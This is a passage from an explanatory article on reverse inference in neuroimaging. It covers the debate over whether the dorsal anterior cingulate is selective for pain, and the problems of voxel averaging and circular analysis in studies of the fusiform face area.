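The reverse map requires a prior probability that a study uses the term. Some terms are far more common than others, so Yarkoni and his colleagues set the prior at 50% for all of them. Bayes' rule then reduces to a comparison of two rates:

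P(term | activity) = P(activity | term) / [P(activity | term) + P(activity | no term)]

Suppose that 20% of the studies that use a term report activity in a voxel, and 5% of the others do. The reverse map shows 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. If 25% of the others do, it shows 0.20 / 0.45, or 44%, and activity in the voxel makes the term less likely. Yarkoni and colleagues found this pattern in several frontal regions, which were consistently active in studies of pain and emotion but active even more often in studies of other topics.

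### The case for pain

The psychologists Lieberman and Eisenberger first made forward maps for 21 terms related to pain, executive control (directing one's own thoughts and actions), conflict, and salience (how much something stands out and demands attention). These maps showed some reliable dACC activity for every term, which confirmed why the region had seemed so hard to interpret. Only the reverse maps for "pain", "painful" and "noxious" covered most of the region.

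They then compared one term from each group at eight evenly spaced points along the midline of the dACC. They used z-scores, which measure how far a result departs from what chance would produce. They counted a z-score above 3.1 as significant, since chance alone would produce a higher score about once in 1,000 tests.

| Term | Studies that use it | Points in the dACC where it is significant | Highest z-score |
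|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 410 | 7 of 8 | 11.98 (in the dACC) |
| Executive | 531 | 0 of 8 | 6.67 (anywhere in the brain) |
| Conflict | 246 | 1 of 8 | 5.46 (anywhere in the brain) |
| Salience | 222 | 0 of 8 | 6.09 (anywhere in the brain) |

At each of the seven points, the z-score for pain was significantly higher than the score for every competing term. Lieberman and Eisenberger had used a lenient threshold to make the competing terms more likely to reach significance. Under Neurosynth's usual, stricter threshold, only pain was significant at any of the points. The peak z-score for pain was also comparable to those of widely accepted pairings, such as 13.30 for "visual" in the visual cortex and 10.41 for "memory" in the hippocampus.

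They also ranked all the psychological terms in the database by z-score, not just these four. "Pain" ranked first at six of the eight points and second to "clinically" at another. At the last point, "chronic pain" ranked first.

These results challenge the common explanation that pain activates the dACC only because pain is salient or conflicts with what a person wants. If that were so, activity in the dACC should predict the terms "salience" or "conflict" at least as well as "pain". Lieberman and Eisenberger found that most of the reverse-map activity for conflict lay just above the dACC, in the supplementary motor area and the tissue in front of it. They suspected that researchers often confuse the two places, because the forward map for the term "dACC" peaks in the supplementary motor area.

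They also compared two sets of pain-related words. The set that gave most weight to touch and bodily sensation mapped onto the somatosensory cortex but not the dACC. The map for the set that gave more weight to words such as "painful" and "chronic" included the dACC. This agrees with studies of people and animals with damage to the region, which suggest that it contributes to the distress of pain but not to locating pain on the body.

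Lieberman and Eisenberger ended the paper with a broader theory, which they called speculative. They proposed that the dACC might respond when something threatens a lasting goal related to survival, such as avoiding injury, while the supplementary motor area handles temporary goals, such as not pressing a button when an X appears. In support, they cited a few studies in which hunger, thirst and breathlessness activated the dACC. But a region that responds to thirst as a threat to survival is not selective for pain, so the theory contradicts the paper's title.

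### Strength of evidence and size of effect

Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, agreed that parts of the dACC are more active in studies of pain than in most others. He objected to inferring selectivity from this association, starting with the use of z-scores.

A z-score depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can produce a higher z-score than a psychotherapy trial with 100, even if the therapy works better. The same applies to terms in Neurosynth. If a hypothetical term appeared in only 40 studies but had the same association with the dACC as pain does at its peak, its z-score would be about 3.7 instead of 12. It would rank far below pain, even though activity in the region would be equally good evidence for both.

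Yarkoni therefore ranked the terms by posterior probability, keeping Neurosynth's prior of 50%. At (0, 22, 26), the top terms were "experiencing" (86%), "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%). At (4, 10, 28), they were "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned", and "pain" was noticeably lower. Further forward, at (-2, 30, 22), "abuse" and "incentive delay" ranked slightly above "nociceptive", which refers to the detection of harmful stimuli.

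Lieberman and Eisenberger had anticipated this approach and rejected it because terms with few studies can have inflated posteriors. They were right about the problem, and a lead of 86% over 82% for a rare term means little, but z-scores do not solve it. As Yarkoni pointed out, if a term has too few studies for a reliable comparison, one should withhold judgment until there are more.

The objection is weaker against the comparison with the three chosen rivals. "Executive" appears in more studies than "pain" but was not significant at any of the eight points, so a shortage of data cannot explain that result. Lieberman and Eisenberger also plotted the posteriors at the eight points and saw much the same pattern. The z-scores mislead when they are used to rank all the terms, and a claim of selectivity depends on that ranking.

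Yarkoni also compared pairs of terms directly, using only studies that featured one term but not the other. Pain studies reported dACC activation significantly more often than studies of emotion or touch, but not significantly more often than studies of salience, fear or autonomic control (the automatic regulation of functions such as heart rate and sweating). Each comparison used only a few hundred studies and could easily miss a real difference, as Yarkoni acknowledged. The result therefore leaves open whether pain studies report dACC activation more often than salience studies.

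### The missing rivals

Yarkoni thought it odd to build the case on a comparison with so few of Neurosynth's more than 3,000 terms. Several published theories connect the dACC with fear, autonomic control or learning what things are worth. Lieberman and Eisenberger left these topics out of their main comparison, although reverse-inference maps for fear, autonomic control and reward all show significant activity in parts of the region.

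In a reply on Lieberman's blog, quoted at length in Yarkoni's *Still not selective* (2015), Lieberman and Eisenberger defended leaving fear and autonomic control out of their comparison. They did not consider these rivals to pain, because they saw all three as part of one family of distress-related processes. By "selective", they said, they meant only that pain activates the dACC more reliably than "the other terms of interest" do, not that nothing else activates it. They would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated" in the title. They also pointed out that Yarkoni's own 2011 paper had used "selectively" after comparing only three terms.

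Yarkoni replied that under the weak definition a researcher can make a region selective for almost anything by choosing which functions are of interest. Someone could compare fear with attention and salience, leave out pain, and report that the dACC is selective for fear. He proposed that a region is selective for a function if it is robustly associated with that function and negligibly with all the other readily available candidates, provided that the researchers have included the main theories in the literature.

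His definition is the more useful one here. Laboratory experiments can include only a few conditions, and everyone understands their claims of selectivity as relative to those conditions, whereas checking another term in Neurosynth takes seconds. If pain, fear and autonomic control are one family, the evidence favours the family as a whole, and "distress" would have been more accurate than "pain" in the title. Yarkoni did not accept even this broader claim, because some researchers who link the dACC to bodily movement do not regard its role as emotional at all.

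### Words in papers and pain in people

Terms in Neurosynth are words used in papers, not measured mental states. Strictly speaking, a posterior of 82% means that if half of all fMRI papers featured the word "pain", a paper reporting activity at that voxel would have an 82% probability of featuring it. Yarkoni considered it reasonable to treat words as rough stand-ins for mental processes when drawing modest conclusions, and often did so himself.

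Neurosynth's automated classifications can be rough. In their 2011 paper, Yarkoni and colleagues checked 265 studies that the software had classified under pain and found 66 that were valid for a standard comparison of painful stimulation with a baseline. A conventional analysis of those 66 still produced a map that closely matched the automated one, with a correlation of 0.84 across voxels. Classification errors evidently do not prevent Neurosynth from producing a good general map of pain, but such a map can still exaggerate how much pain differs from the processes it is compared with.

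The experiments themselves are one cause of exaggeration. Researchers produce pain in a scanner by attaching a device to the skin and turning it up until it hurts. They usually produce fear or disgust by showing photographs, which few people find very upsetting. If the dACC responded equally to pain and fear of the same intensity, pain studies would still report activity there more often, because their participants feel more pain than participants in fear studies feel fear. The Bayes factor would then be higher for pain than for fear, even though the dACC was not selective for pain.

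Yarkoni was almost certain that something like this had happened. Compared with studies of nearly any other term, pain studies showed more activity across much of the brain, well beyond the regions associated with pain, and very few regions showed less. He knew of no good way to correct for the difference, because published coordinates do not record how strongly each participant felt what the experimenters meant them to feel.

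Researchers' expectations can also affect the database. If they expect pain to activate the dACC, they may be more likely to report activity there than elsewhere, and those reports then strengthen the expectation. Lieberman and Eisenberger listed this among the limitations of their study. Yarkoni considered the concern legitimate but overstated, and thought the strength of the experimental stimulus mattered more.

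### How the prior changes the answer

The 82% probability of pain at (0, 22, 26) assumes that half of all studies concern pain. Dividing 0.82 by 0.18 gives a Bayes factor of about 4.6, which can be combined with any prior.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of studies concern pain. The prior odds are then 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by the Bayes factor of 4.6 gives posterior odds of 0.24, which is a probability of 0.24 / 1.24, or about 19%. The conclusion changes from "probably pain" to "probably not pain", although the brain activity and its Bayes factor are the same as before.

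| Prior probability of pain | Posterior after activity at (0, 22, 26) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 3.5% | 14% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 98% |

About 3.5% of Neurosynth studies actually used the term "pain." When Yarkoni recalculated the reverse map with this prior, most voxels in the dACC had a posterior probability of 10% or less. The highest values in the brain, between 15 and 20%, were in the posterior insula.

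"Motor" appeared in about 18% of studies. With real frequencies as priors, its posterior was higher than that of "pain" throughout the dACC, although "pain" had the higher z-score in most of it. For example, activity at (0, 22, 26) raises the probability of "pain" from 3.5% to 14%. The probability of "motor" would stay at 18% if the activity were unrelated to it, and would fall to 14% only if the activity cut its odds by about a quarter.

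Yarkoni did not claim that 3.5% was the right prior either, since pain may be far more common in life than in the fMRI literature. He had set every prior to 50% on the website because, with real frequencies, rare terms would hardly ever come out ahead of common ones. A researcher interpreting a scan needs a prior for that experiment. It might be 90% if the volunteer has a hot plate on one arm, and 1% if the volunteer is looking at pictures of houses. Activity in the dACC would not change the researcher's estimate much in either case.

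Lieberman and Eisenberger had written on the blog that they wanted to know whether the accumulated evidence supported reverse inferences from the dACC, not to compare effect sizes. Yarkoni answered that a reverse inference is a statement about probability, and that a z-score cannot provide one because it does not depend on the prior.

His argument about priors is decisive against inferring from dACC activity that a person is in pain. It has less force against the claim of selectivity, because the Bayes factor for pain is 4.6 under any prior. However, other terms have Bayes factors of about the same size, and this does count against selectivity.

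### A count by hand and a reply

In 2016, Wager, Atlas and colleagues, including Yarkoni and Poldrack, continued the dispute in *Pain in the ACC?*, a letter in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the original paper. They picked one of the seven points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found to be selective for pain, at (0, 10, 34), where pain-related words topped Neurosynth's list. The database contained 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of that point. Wager and members of his laboratory read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and noted each study's topic.

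Only 12% of the 240 studies were about pain, and 19% were about bodily sensations of any kind, including pain and touch. Half were about cognition, which includes attention, memory and language, and 20% were about social or emotional processes. The rest were hard to classify or irrelevant, for example because their participants had only rested.

Lieberman, Eisenberger and two colleagues replied in the same journal, calling in their title for "hit rate-adjusted effects" and posterior probabilities with "fair priors". A topic's hit rate is the proportion of studies on it that report activity at the location. Simply counting the studies that report activity there favours popular topics. If half of all fMRI studies are about cognition, then half of the studies that report activity at any given point will be about cognition, even if that point has no role in cognition.

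A rough calculation from the published figures shows how much the prior matters. If the first 240 studies are typical, about 78 of the 647 studies that reported activation in the region (12%) were about pain. Neurosynth had 410 studies that used the word "pain", so about 19% of pain studies reported activation there. The other 569 studies with activation came from a pool of about 10,500, a rate of 5.4%. The Bayes factor for pain is therefore about 3.5, and with a prior of 50% the posterior is 78%. The 12% from the hand count and the high percentages in Neurosynth's reverse maps describe almost the same evidence with different priors.

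The reply was therefore right that a figure of 12% does not make the link with pain weak. But a prior that treats all topics equally is not realistic for any particular experiment. A Bayes factor of 3.5 is also only just above the range that counts as weak under Jeffreys's convention, and about four in five pain studies reported no activity near the point.

Wager and colleagues also made an argument that does not depend on priors. The dACC contains about 550 million neurons. Electrical recordings and experiments that control neurons with light have found dACC cells that respond during foraging, attention, emotion, movement and the expectation of reward, and only a small minority of the cells are related to pain. Wager and colleagues considered it a mistake from the start to look for one word or phrase to describe all these cells.

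### Pain and rejection in the same voxels

Much of the interest in the dACC goes back to a 2003 study by Eisenberger, Lieberman and a colleague, in which social exclusion appeared to activate it. They concluded that social exclusion and physical pain share a brain mechanism. Yarkoni later noted that the location they reported, (-6, 8, 45), is outside the area they now call the dACC. In Neurosynth, that location is associated with movement and has no significant association with pain. Yarkoni conceded that his 2011 paper had also put the label "dACC" in the wrong place.

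Even activity in exactly the same voxels does not prove that two experiences share a mechanism. Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, tested this with 60 people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up and felt intensely rejected. In one task, they felt either painful heat or warmth on the forearm. In another, they looked at a photograph of either their former partner, while thinking about the break-up, or a close friend, while thinking about a good experience they had shared. They rated the painful heat and the former partner about equally unpleasant, with averages of 4.1 and 4.3 on a five-point scale.

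In an ordinary contrast, both the heat and the former partner activated the dACC. Woo's team then used decoding, which trains a classifier to predict a condition from the pattern of activity across many voxels. Using only voxels in the dACC, they trained one classifier to distinguish heat from warmth and another to distinguish former partners from friends, then tested each on people whose scans were not used to train it.

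| Classifier trained on the dACC | Accuracy for heat or warmth | Accuracy for former partner or friend |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 85% | 50% |
| Rejection | 51% | 71% |

Each classifier did well on the distinction it was trained on but no better than chance (50%) on the other, and the two patterns of voxel weights were essentially uncorrelated (r = -0.04). If both patterns had reflected one general process, such as salience or unpleasantness, each classifier should have performed above chance on the other's task.

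Woo's team also looked at resting brain scans from 91 other people. When dACC activity resembled the pain pattern, it tended to rise and fall with activity in the thalamus and posterior insula, and when it resembled the rejection pattern, it tended to rise and fall with activity in regions involved in thinking about other people. The two patterns therefore seem to belong to different networks that overlap in the dACC.

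In an earlier study of 40 of these volunteers, some of the same researchers had interpreted the overlapping activity as a sign that pain and rejection share a representation. They now withdrew that interpretation because they had analysed patterns of activity instead of overall activity, not because they had added 20 volunteers.

With about 60 people, an accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy slightly above 60%, so the patterns may be slightly similar. Former partners also differ from friends in ways other than rejection. When the volunteers described their thoughts about the former partner, 40% of their negative emotional words expressed sadness, 23% anger and only 10% pain. Woo and colleagues did find patterns that carried over between pain and rejection outside the core pain regions, including in the striatum and the posterior cingulate.

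Because the BOLD signal is blurred, the method is also better at showing differences than similarities. Different groups of neurons can produce similar patterns across voxels, but according to Woo's team, distinct patterns imply that the underlying neural activity differs.

Lieberman and Eisenberger objected that studies of this kind compare only the few tasks the experimenters included, so they cannot show whether pain explains dACC activity better than, for example, working memory does. They are right, but Woo's experiment weakens one of their arguments. To support the theory about survival goals, they cited a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which rejection most reliably activated a point in the dACC where Neurosynth's leading term is "pain". They treated the shared location as a sign of a shared function, but Woo's team had found that rejection and pain produced different patterns of activity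 within the same region.

### What curation by hand can repair

Kent, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosynth Compose*, presented a successor to Neurosynth that returns the choice of studies to people. Software still collects the coordinates, and the database has over 30,000 studies, compared with about 4,200 in BrainMap. Users search it, read the papers, discard those that do not fit their question and mark which of the remaining coordinates to analyse.

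This fixes two faults of the original, the first being its reliance on word counts. "Pain" can be equally frequent in a paper on burns and a paper on heartbreak, and Kent's team gives this confusion of physical with social pain as an example of what the old software could not avoid. A person who reads the papers can tell the two apart, and can also see when a paper uses "salience" in an unusual sense or mentions pain often although its experiment caused none.

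Neurosynth's second fault was pooling all the coordinates in a paper. A study might report one set for heat compared with warmth, another for patients compared with healthy people and a third for decreases in activity, and the software counted them all as activity in a pain study. In Neurosynth Compose, users can separate the sets and keep only the contrast they need. They can also correct extraction errors and share their corrections, although the platform allows different users to annotate the same study differently.

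The platform can test whether activity at a location is more common in the chosen studies than in a large reference set, such as the original Neurosynth database. Kent and colleagues call this an "association test" and note that it was formerly called a "reverse inference" test. The new name is more accurate, because the test can show that dACC activity is unusually common in pain studies but not how likely a person with an active dACC is to be in pain. That probability also depends on the prior probability of pain, which careful selection of studies does not supply.

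Researchers who select studies by hand must also choose which other mental states to compare with pain, and they may collect an excellent set of pain studies but none on fear. They cannot recover activity that the original papers left out of their tables, or include experiments that nobody has run. If the pain studies used strong heat and the fear studies used mild photographs, selecting them by hand does not make the two equally intense. Woo's team could compare pain and rejection at similar levels of distress because the same volunteers had rated both.

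## What a voxel in the fusiform face area mixes together

Each coordinate in a database began as a voxel that averaged the activity of a great many cells, and choosing studies more carefully does not change that. This averaging can hide detail even in the fusiform face area (FFA), where the case for a single function is much stronger than in the dACC. The FFA is a small patch of cortex on the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, and it responds more strongly to pictures of faces than of objects. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who described the area with two colleagues in 1997, later wrote that face perception has its own "private piece of real estate in the brain".

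The FFA's selectivity has also held up in a comparison with many alternatives, the kind of test that Yarkoni found missing for the dACC. Downing, Chan and colleagues (2006), in *Domain specificity in visual cortex*, showed 12 people scenes and 19 categories of object, the broadest survey of its kind at the time, and again found that the area was selective for faces. But such a survey compares the responses of whole voxels, so it can't show whether the cells inside them share the preference.

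### How many cells share one value

Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* puts the contents of a voxel at "a million or so brain cells". If that voxel is a cube 2.5 mm wide, the density is about 64,000 cells per cubic millimetre. Density varies across the cortex, so the numbers below are rough, but they show how much tissue a single value covers at the relevant resolutions.

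| Voxel size (mm) | Volume (cubic mm) | Approximate number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3.125 × 3.125 × 4 | 39 | 2,500,000 |
| 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 | 16 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.4 × 1.4 × 2 | 3.9 | 250,000 |
| 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 | 2.0 | 125,000 |
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1.0 | 64,000 |
| 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.064 | 4,000 |

The true resolution is coarser than the voxel size. The BOLD signal comes from blood, and the veins that drain an active patch of cortex carry its blood past tissue that may have been inactive. A voxel over a large vein can therefore show activity from some distance away. Stronger magnets and scanning methods that are less sensitive to large vessels reduce this effect.

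Smoothing the data adds more blur by replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours'. This reduces noise and makes it easier to line up different people's brains, but it can merge two separate patches into one. In *Functional Subdomains within Human FFA*, Çukur, Huth and colleagues (2013) smoothed the scans they used to find the face area with a bell-shaped filter 4 mm wide at half its height. Their voxels measured 2.24 × 2.24 × 3.5 mm, so only about a fifth of each smoothed value came from the voxel itself. They did not smooth the data from their main experiment.

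Head movement also mixes signals from neighbouring tissue. If the head shifts by 1 mm, a 1 mm voxel covers the tissue that its neighbour covered before. Software can realign the images, but the corrected positions rarely match the original grid, so the program has to estimate each new value from several old ones. Each round of estimation blurs the image slightly. Çukur's team combined all its corrections into one step to limit this blurring.

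### Two kinds of voxel with the same average

Suppose that a cell's response to a picture can be 0, 1 or 2, and that a voxel reports the average over its cells. Two very different voxels then give the same result:

| Cells in the voxel | Average response to faces | Average response to bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Half respond 2 to faces and 0 to bodies, half respond 0 to faces and 2 to bodies | 1 | 1 |
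| All respond 1 to faces and 1 to bodies | 1 | 1 |

A voxel that contains two specialized populations, one for faces and one for bodies, can produce the same average signals as a voxel with a single population that handles both. A researcher who sees only the averages can't tell the two voxels apart, although they support opposite claims about how the tissue works.

An uneven mixture causes the same problem. If three-quarters of the cells respond only to faces and a quarter only to bodies, the average response is 1.5 to faces and 0.5 to bodies. A voxel whose cells all prefer faces by three to one gives the same averages. A moderate preference in a voxel may therefore come from cells that each have a moderate preference, or from unequal numbers of cells that each respond to only one category.

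Whether smaller voxels help depends on how the cells are arranged. If face cells and body cells form separate clumps 2 mm across, many 1 mm voxels will fall inside a single clump and respond to only one category. If the two kinds are intermingled cell by cell, a 1 mm voxel is as mixed as a 3 mm one. So a scan that separates two responses shows that they come from different places, but failure to separate them is consistent with either arrangement.

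### Faces and bodies at two resolutions

Pictures of bodies without faces also activate the fusiform gyrus. Peelen (2005), in *Selectivity for the human body in the fusiform gyrus*, reported that in individual people the peak response to bodies lay close to the peak response to faces but was distinct from it. The body-selective region responded more to stick figures than to scrambled versions of them, but the face-selective region did not. The two regions were still close enough for ordinary voxels to straddle the border between them.

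Rebecca Schwarzlose, Chris Baker and Kanwisher tested this in 2005 by scanning at two resolutions. The standard voxels measured 3.125 × 3.125 × 4 mm and the small ones 1.4 × 1.4 × 2 mm, a tenth of the volume. At each resolution, they used a functional localizer, a short separate test that finds a region in an individual by how it responds, and then measured the regions' responses in new data.

With the smaller voxels, the face area became more selective for faces and the neighbouring body area more selective for bodies, as one would expect if some of the face area's response to bodies had come from the body area. Some of the smaller voxels still responded to both categories in the localizer. When the team excluded these, the remaining face voxels responded no more to bodies than to control objects, and the remaining body voxels no more to faces.

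The result is good evidence that part of the fusiform gyrus responds to faces and not to bodies. The team picked the voxels with one set of scans and measured them with another, so the selection did not guarantee the outcome. But the conclusion covers only the voxels they kept. Each voxel they left out held around 250,000 cells, and might have contained separate populations for faces and bodies or one population that responds to both.

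Kim, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminable spatial patterns of activation for faces and bodies*, also scanned at high resolution but found less separation. Compared with houses, faces and bodies activated largely the same parts of the fusiform gyrus. When the team compared faces directly with bodies, they found no region that responded significantly more to one than to the other. The pattern of activity across voxels still differed between the two, even where the overall strength did not. The choice of comparison probably explains part of the disagreement. Faces and bodies differ from houses in many of the same ways, such as belonging to living things, so comparing each with houses will tend to show what they share. The direct comparison may also have had too little data to detect a difference.

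### Apparent patches for cars and sculptures

In *High-resolution imaging reveals highly selective nonface clusters in the fusiform face area*, Grill-Spector, Sayres and Ress (2006) used 1 mm voxels to image the area while people viewed faces, animals, cars and abstract sculptures. Small clusters of voxels that responded strongly to faces appeared to lie among others that seemed just as selective for animals, cars or sculptures.

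Face clusters were the most numerous, which would explain why the area as a whole responds most strongly to faces. According to Grill-Spector and colleagues, standard fMRI had averaged over highly selective populations of different sizes, as in the uneven mixture above. They concluded that visual processing in the region "is not exclusive to faces". If they were right, the name "fusiform face area" described only the largest group of cells in the region.

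Two letters in the January 2007 issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, which had published the paper, challenged the analysis. In one, Baker, Hutchison and Kanwisher, two of whom had worked on the 2005 study of faces and bodies, objected that the Stanford team had used the same data to choose voxels and to measure them. The team had sorted the voxels by the category that produced the largest response, then reported how strongly each group preferred its category.

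That procedure produces apparent preferences even where none exist. If a voxel responds equally to all four categories, random noise in the measurements will still make one category come out highest. With normally distributed noise, the highest of the four measurements is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the true value and the other three are 0.34 below it, so the voxel appears to prefer one category by an average of 1.37 standard deviations.

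Averaging over hundreds of voxels makes the false preference look more precise but does not remove it, because chance has inflated the response to the chosen category in every one of them. Neighbouring voxels also share some of their noise, partly through the blurring described above, so the chosen voxels tend to form clusters that look like patches of specialized tissue. Smaller voxels make all this worse. A 1 mm voxel has a thirty-ninth of the volume of the larger voxels in the 2005 study, so its signal is much weaker, but the scanner noise does not shrink in proportion.

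The remedy is to choose voxels with one half of the data and measure their responses with the other half. Noise that made a voxel seem to prefer cars in the first half is as likely to have the opposite effect in the second, so only real preferences remain. Baker and his colleagues repeated the experiment in three people. They found the same apparent patches when they analysed their data as the Stanford team had, but only the selectivity for faces remained when they measured the chosen voxels with independent data.

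They also applied the original analysis to voxels outside the brain and found the same pattern of apparent selectivity. The analysis therefore can't serve as evidence of selective patches in the brain, although three people are too few to rule out weak preferences for cars or sculptures in the face area.

### An index that turned noise into perfect selectivity

The other letter was Simmons, Bellgowan and Martin (2007), in *Measuring selectivity in fMRI data*. It concerned the formula for selectivity, which would have caused trouble even with independent data. An index of this type compares the response to the preferred category, P, with the average response to the others, N:

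index = (P − N) / (|P| + |N|)

The vertical bars denote absolute value. An index of 0 means no preference, and 1 should mean that the voxel responds to only one category.

Suppose a voxel has responses of 0.11, 0.10, 0.08 and −0.20 to four categories. The first three are almost equal, so nobody would describe the voxel as selective for the first. But the negative response pulls the average of the last three down to −0.007. The numerator and denominator of the index are then both 0.11 + 0.007, so the index is exactly 1.0. If the last response had been 0.05 instead of −0.20, the index would have been 0.18.

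Whenever N is below zero and P is positive, the index is 1.0, no matter how small the difference between them. Negative values are common because researchers measure responses relative to a baseline, and noise in a small voxel often pushes a weak response below it. The index was therefore most misleading at the high resolution that made the study interesting.

The Stanford team published a correction in 2007, which the review *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* describes as "a partial retraction". The original paper's title includes the phrase "highly selective nonface clusters", but by 2012 other researchers were citing the paper as evidence that the face area has no reliable selectivity for objects.

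Baker, Simmons and Bellgowan later joined Nikolaus Kriegeskorte in writing *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, a general warning about the first error. The paper calls it "double dipping", the use of one data set both for selection and for selective analysis. The problem affects any field that records far more data than it can report in detail. Splitting the data to avoid this has since become common in work on the face area. For example, *Left hemisphere abnormalities in face-selective activation and functional connectivity in developmental prosopagnosia*, a study of people with lifelong difficulty recognizing faces, uses three of each person's four scans to find the most face-selective voxels and measures those voxels in the fourth. It repeats the process with a different scan left out each time.

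### Car experts

After the correction, faces seemed to be the only category with reliable patches in the face area. A group at Vanderbilt University suspected that this result depended on which people researchers had scanned. The psychologist Isabel Gauthier had argued since the 1990s that the area helps people tell apart visually similar things they know well. Few people know cars as well as nearly everyone knows faces. In earlier scans, the face area had responded to cars in car experts and to birds in bird experts, but the voxels were so large that the response could have come from neighbouring tissue.

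McGugin, Gatenby and colleagues (2012), in *High-resolution imaging of expertise reveals reliable object selectivity*, therefore used voxels 1.25 mm wide to scan 25 people at 7 tesla, more than twice the magnetic field of an ordinary research scanner. Outside the scanner, each person judged whether pairs of pictures showed the same make and model of car. The 13 who considered themselves car experts did better than the rest. In the scanner, everyone looked at faces, animals, cars, planes and scrambled images, and pressed a button when a picture appeared twice in a row.

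The team sorted voxels by the category they responded to most in half of the data, then measured their responses in the other half. In the first half, about 46% of the voxels in the face area responded most to faces, 24% to animals, 12% to cars and 13% to planes. In the second half, the face voxels still responded clearly more to faces than to the other categories. The animal voxels responded about equally to animals and faces, and more to both than to cars or planes, perhaps because animals have faces too. The car and plane voxels, a quarter of the total, did not respond reliably more to any category. This result, from a much larger group, agrees with Baker's from three people.

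For selectivity, McGugin and colleagues used an index that takes account of noise:

d<sub>a</sub> = (mean response to preferred category − mean response to others) / √[(variance for preferred + variance for others) / 2]

This score gives a voxel's preference in units of the variation between measurements. A voxel with average responses of 0.11, 0.10, 0.08 and −0.20, each varying with a standard deviation of 0.5, would score 0.23 instead of a perfect 1.0. The average score for faces in the face area was 0.36. If the responses are roughly normally distributed, a voxel with that score would respond more strongly to a face than to something else only about 60% of the time. Much of the variation is measurement noise, so the cells may be far more selective than this, and averaging over many voxels and pictures makes the whole area's preference clear. But a single response from one small voxel is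 weak evidence of whether the person saw a face.

But the better people were at telling cars apart, the more strongly their face area responded to cars compared with animals. This was true even of voxels that responded most to faces. In the left face area, for example, the correlation between expertise and selectivity for cars in these voxels was 0.60. The team repeated the experiment with 26 new people and again found that selectivity for cars rose with expertise.

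The effect was also confined to a small area around the point of greatest face selectivity, about 200 square millimetres in the right hemisphere and about 50 in the left. It was present in the central 25 square millimetres but absent from a ring 8 to 10 mm from the peak. Leakage from neighbouring tissue should produce the opposite pattern, with the effect strongest at the edge.

### What the car experiment leaves open

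Car experts may pay more attention to cars, which would raise activity in much of the visual cortex. McGugin and colleagues replied that attention should then have produced an effect at least as large in surrounding tissue, where more cells respond to objects. They also found that skill at telling planes apart predicted the right face area's response to planes about as well as skill with cars predicted its response to cars, although only three participants reported above-average expertise with planes. Skill therefore seemed to matter more than interest. These are reasonable answers, but the first depends on the outer ring of tissue, and only 12 people had a right face area large enough to include one. With that few people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in the ring.

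The correlations are also imprecise. With about 20 people, a measured correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from 0.2 to 0.8. They also concern the difference between responses to cars and animals, part of which may come from weaker responses to animals. Selectivity for animals did fall as car expertise rose, which the Vanderbilt group saw as a sign that the categories compete for the same tissue. But the study measured expertise that people already had, so people with an unusual face area may have found it easier to become car experts.

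Another objection to earlier studies of expertise is that the objects may have resembled faces. Some of these studies trained people to recognize artificial objects, and *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* mentions experiments suggesting that the objects' face-like parts activated the face area. Cars seen from the front can look a little like faces too, but this explains the Vanderbilt result less well. Experts and novices saw the same pictures, so the resemblance would have to affect experts more.

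The broader theory is that experts recognize objects as wholes, as people do with faces, and that the face area supports this way of seeing. *Beyond perceptual expertise* traces this theory to a study in which dog experts, but not other people, had unusual trouble recognizing upside-down dogs, as nearly everyone does with upside-down faces. A later attempt to repeat the finding failed. If the behavioural evidence is weak, a response to cars in the face area does not by itself show that experts see cars as they see faces, because that conclusion would be a reverse inference from activity in a region whose function is disputed.

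McGugin and colleagues acknowledged that their scans could not determine whether the same neurons respond to faces and cars. A voxel 1.25 mm wide holds roughly 125,000 cells. In a car expert, it might contain face cells that also respond to cars, or a few thousand car cells scattered among the face cells. These possibilities match the two lines of the mixture example, with cars in place of bodies. The team argued that face and car cells this close together would still suggest a common function, but this is weaker than showing that the same cells respond to both.

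### Recordings from single cells

Electrodes can record the individual neurons whose activity a voxel averages. In 2006, Doris Tsao and colleagues used fMRI to find the largest face-selective patch in each of two macaques, then recorded from single neurons inside it. Of the neurons that responded to pictures, 97% were strongly selective for faces. In this patch, the preference seen in the scanner came from a population made up almost entirely of face-selective neurons, rather than from an uneven mixture of neurons selective for different things.

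No scan could have established that, and it makes a nearly uniform population in the human face area more plausible, though it doesn't prove there is one. Monkeys and people may differ, and so may the face patches within one brain. McGugin and colleagues also pointed out that the pictures in such studies mostly showed objects with which the animals had little experience. Testing a monkey that has never needed to tell cars apart can't show whether face cells would learn to respond to cars. Even a small minority of cells that prefer something other than faces could matter, since 3% of the cells in a cubic millimetre of cortex would be about 2,000 cells.

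Electrical recordings from inside the skull come mainly from patients who have electrodes for medical reasons. Engell and McCarthy (2014), in *Face, eye, and body selective responses in fusiform gyrus and adjacent cortex*, recorded from 12 patients as they looked at faces, isolated eyes, headless bodies and flowers. They found 69 sites that responded selectively to faces, eyes or bodies compared with flowers. The electrodes sit on the brain's surface and track electrical changes far faster than an fMRI scanner can, but each one, like a voxel, combines the activity of many neurons.

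### More pictures instead of smaller voxels

Tests with only a few categories can miss differences between voxels at any resolution. Two voxels that both prefer faces to cars and houses will look alike in such a test, even if one also responds to animals and the other to people talking. To look for such differences, Çukur and colleagues showed five people two hours of silent film clips during the main phase of scanning and labelled the objects and actions in each second, using 1,705 categories. They then fitted a model for each voxel that predicted its response from the labels, and tested the predictions on clips not used in the fitting.

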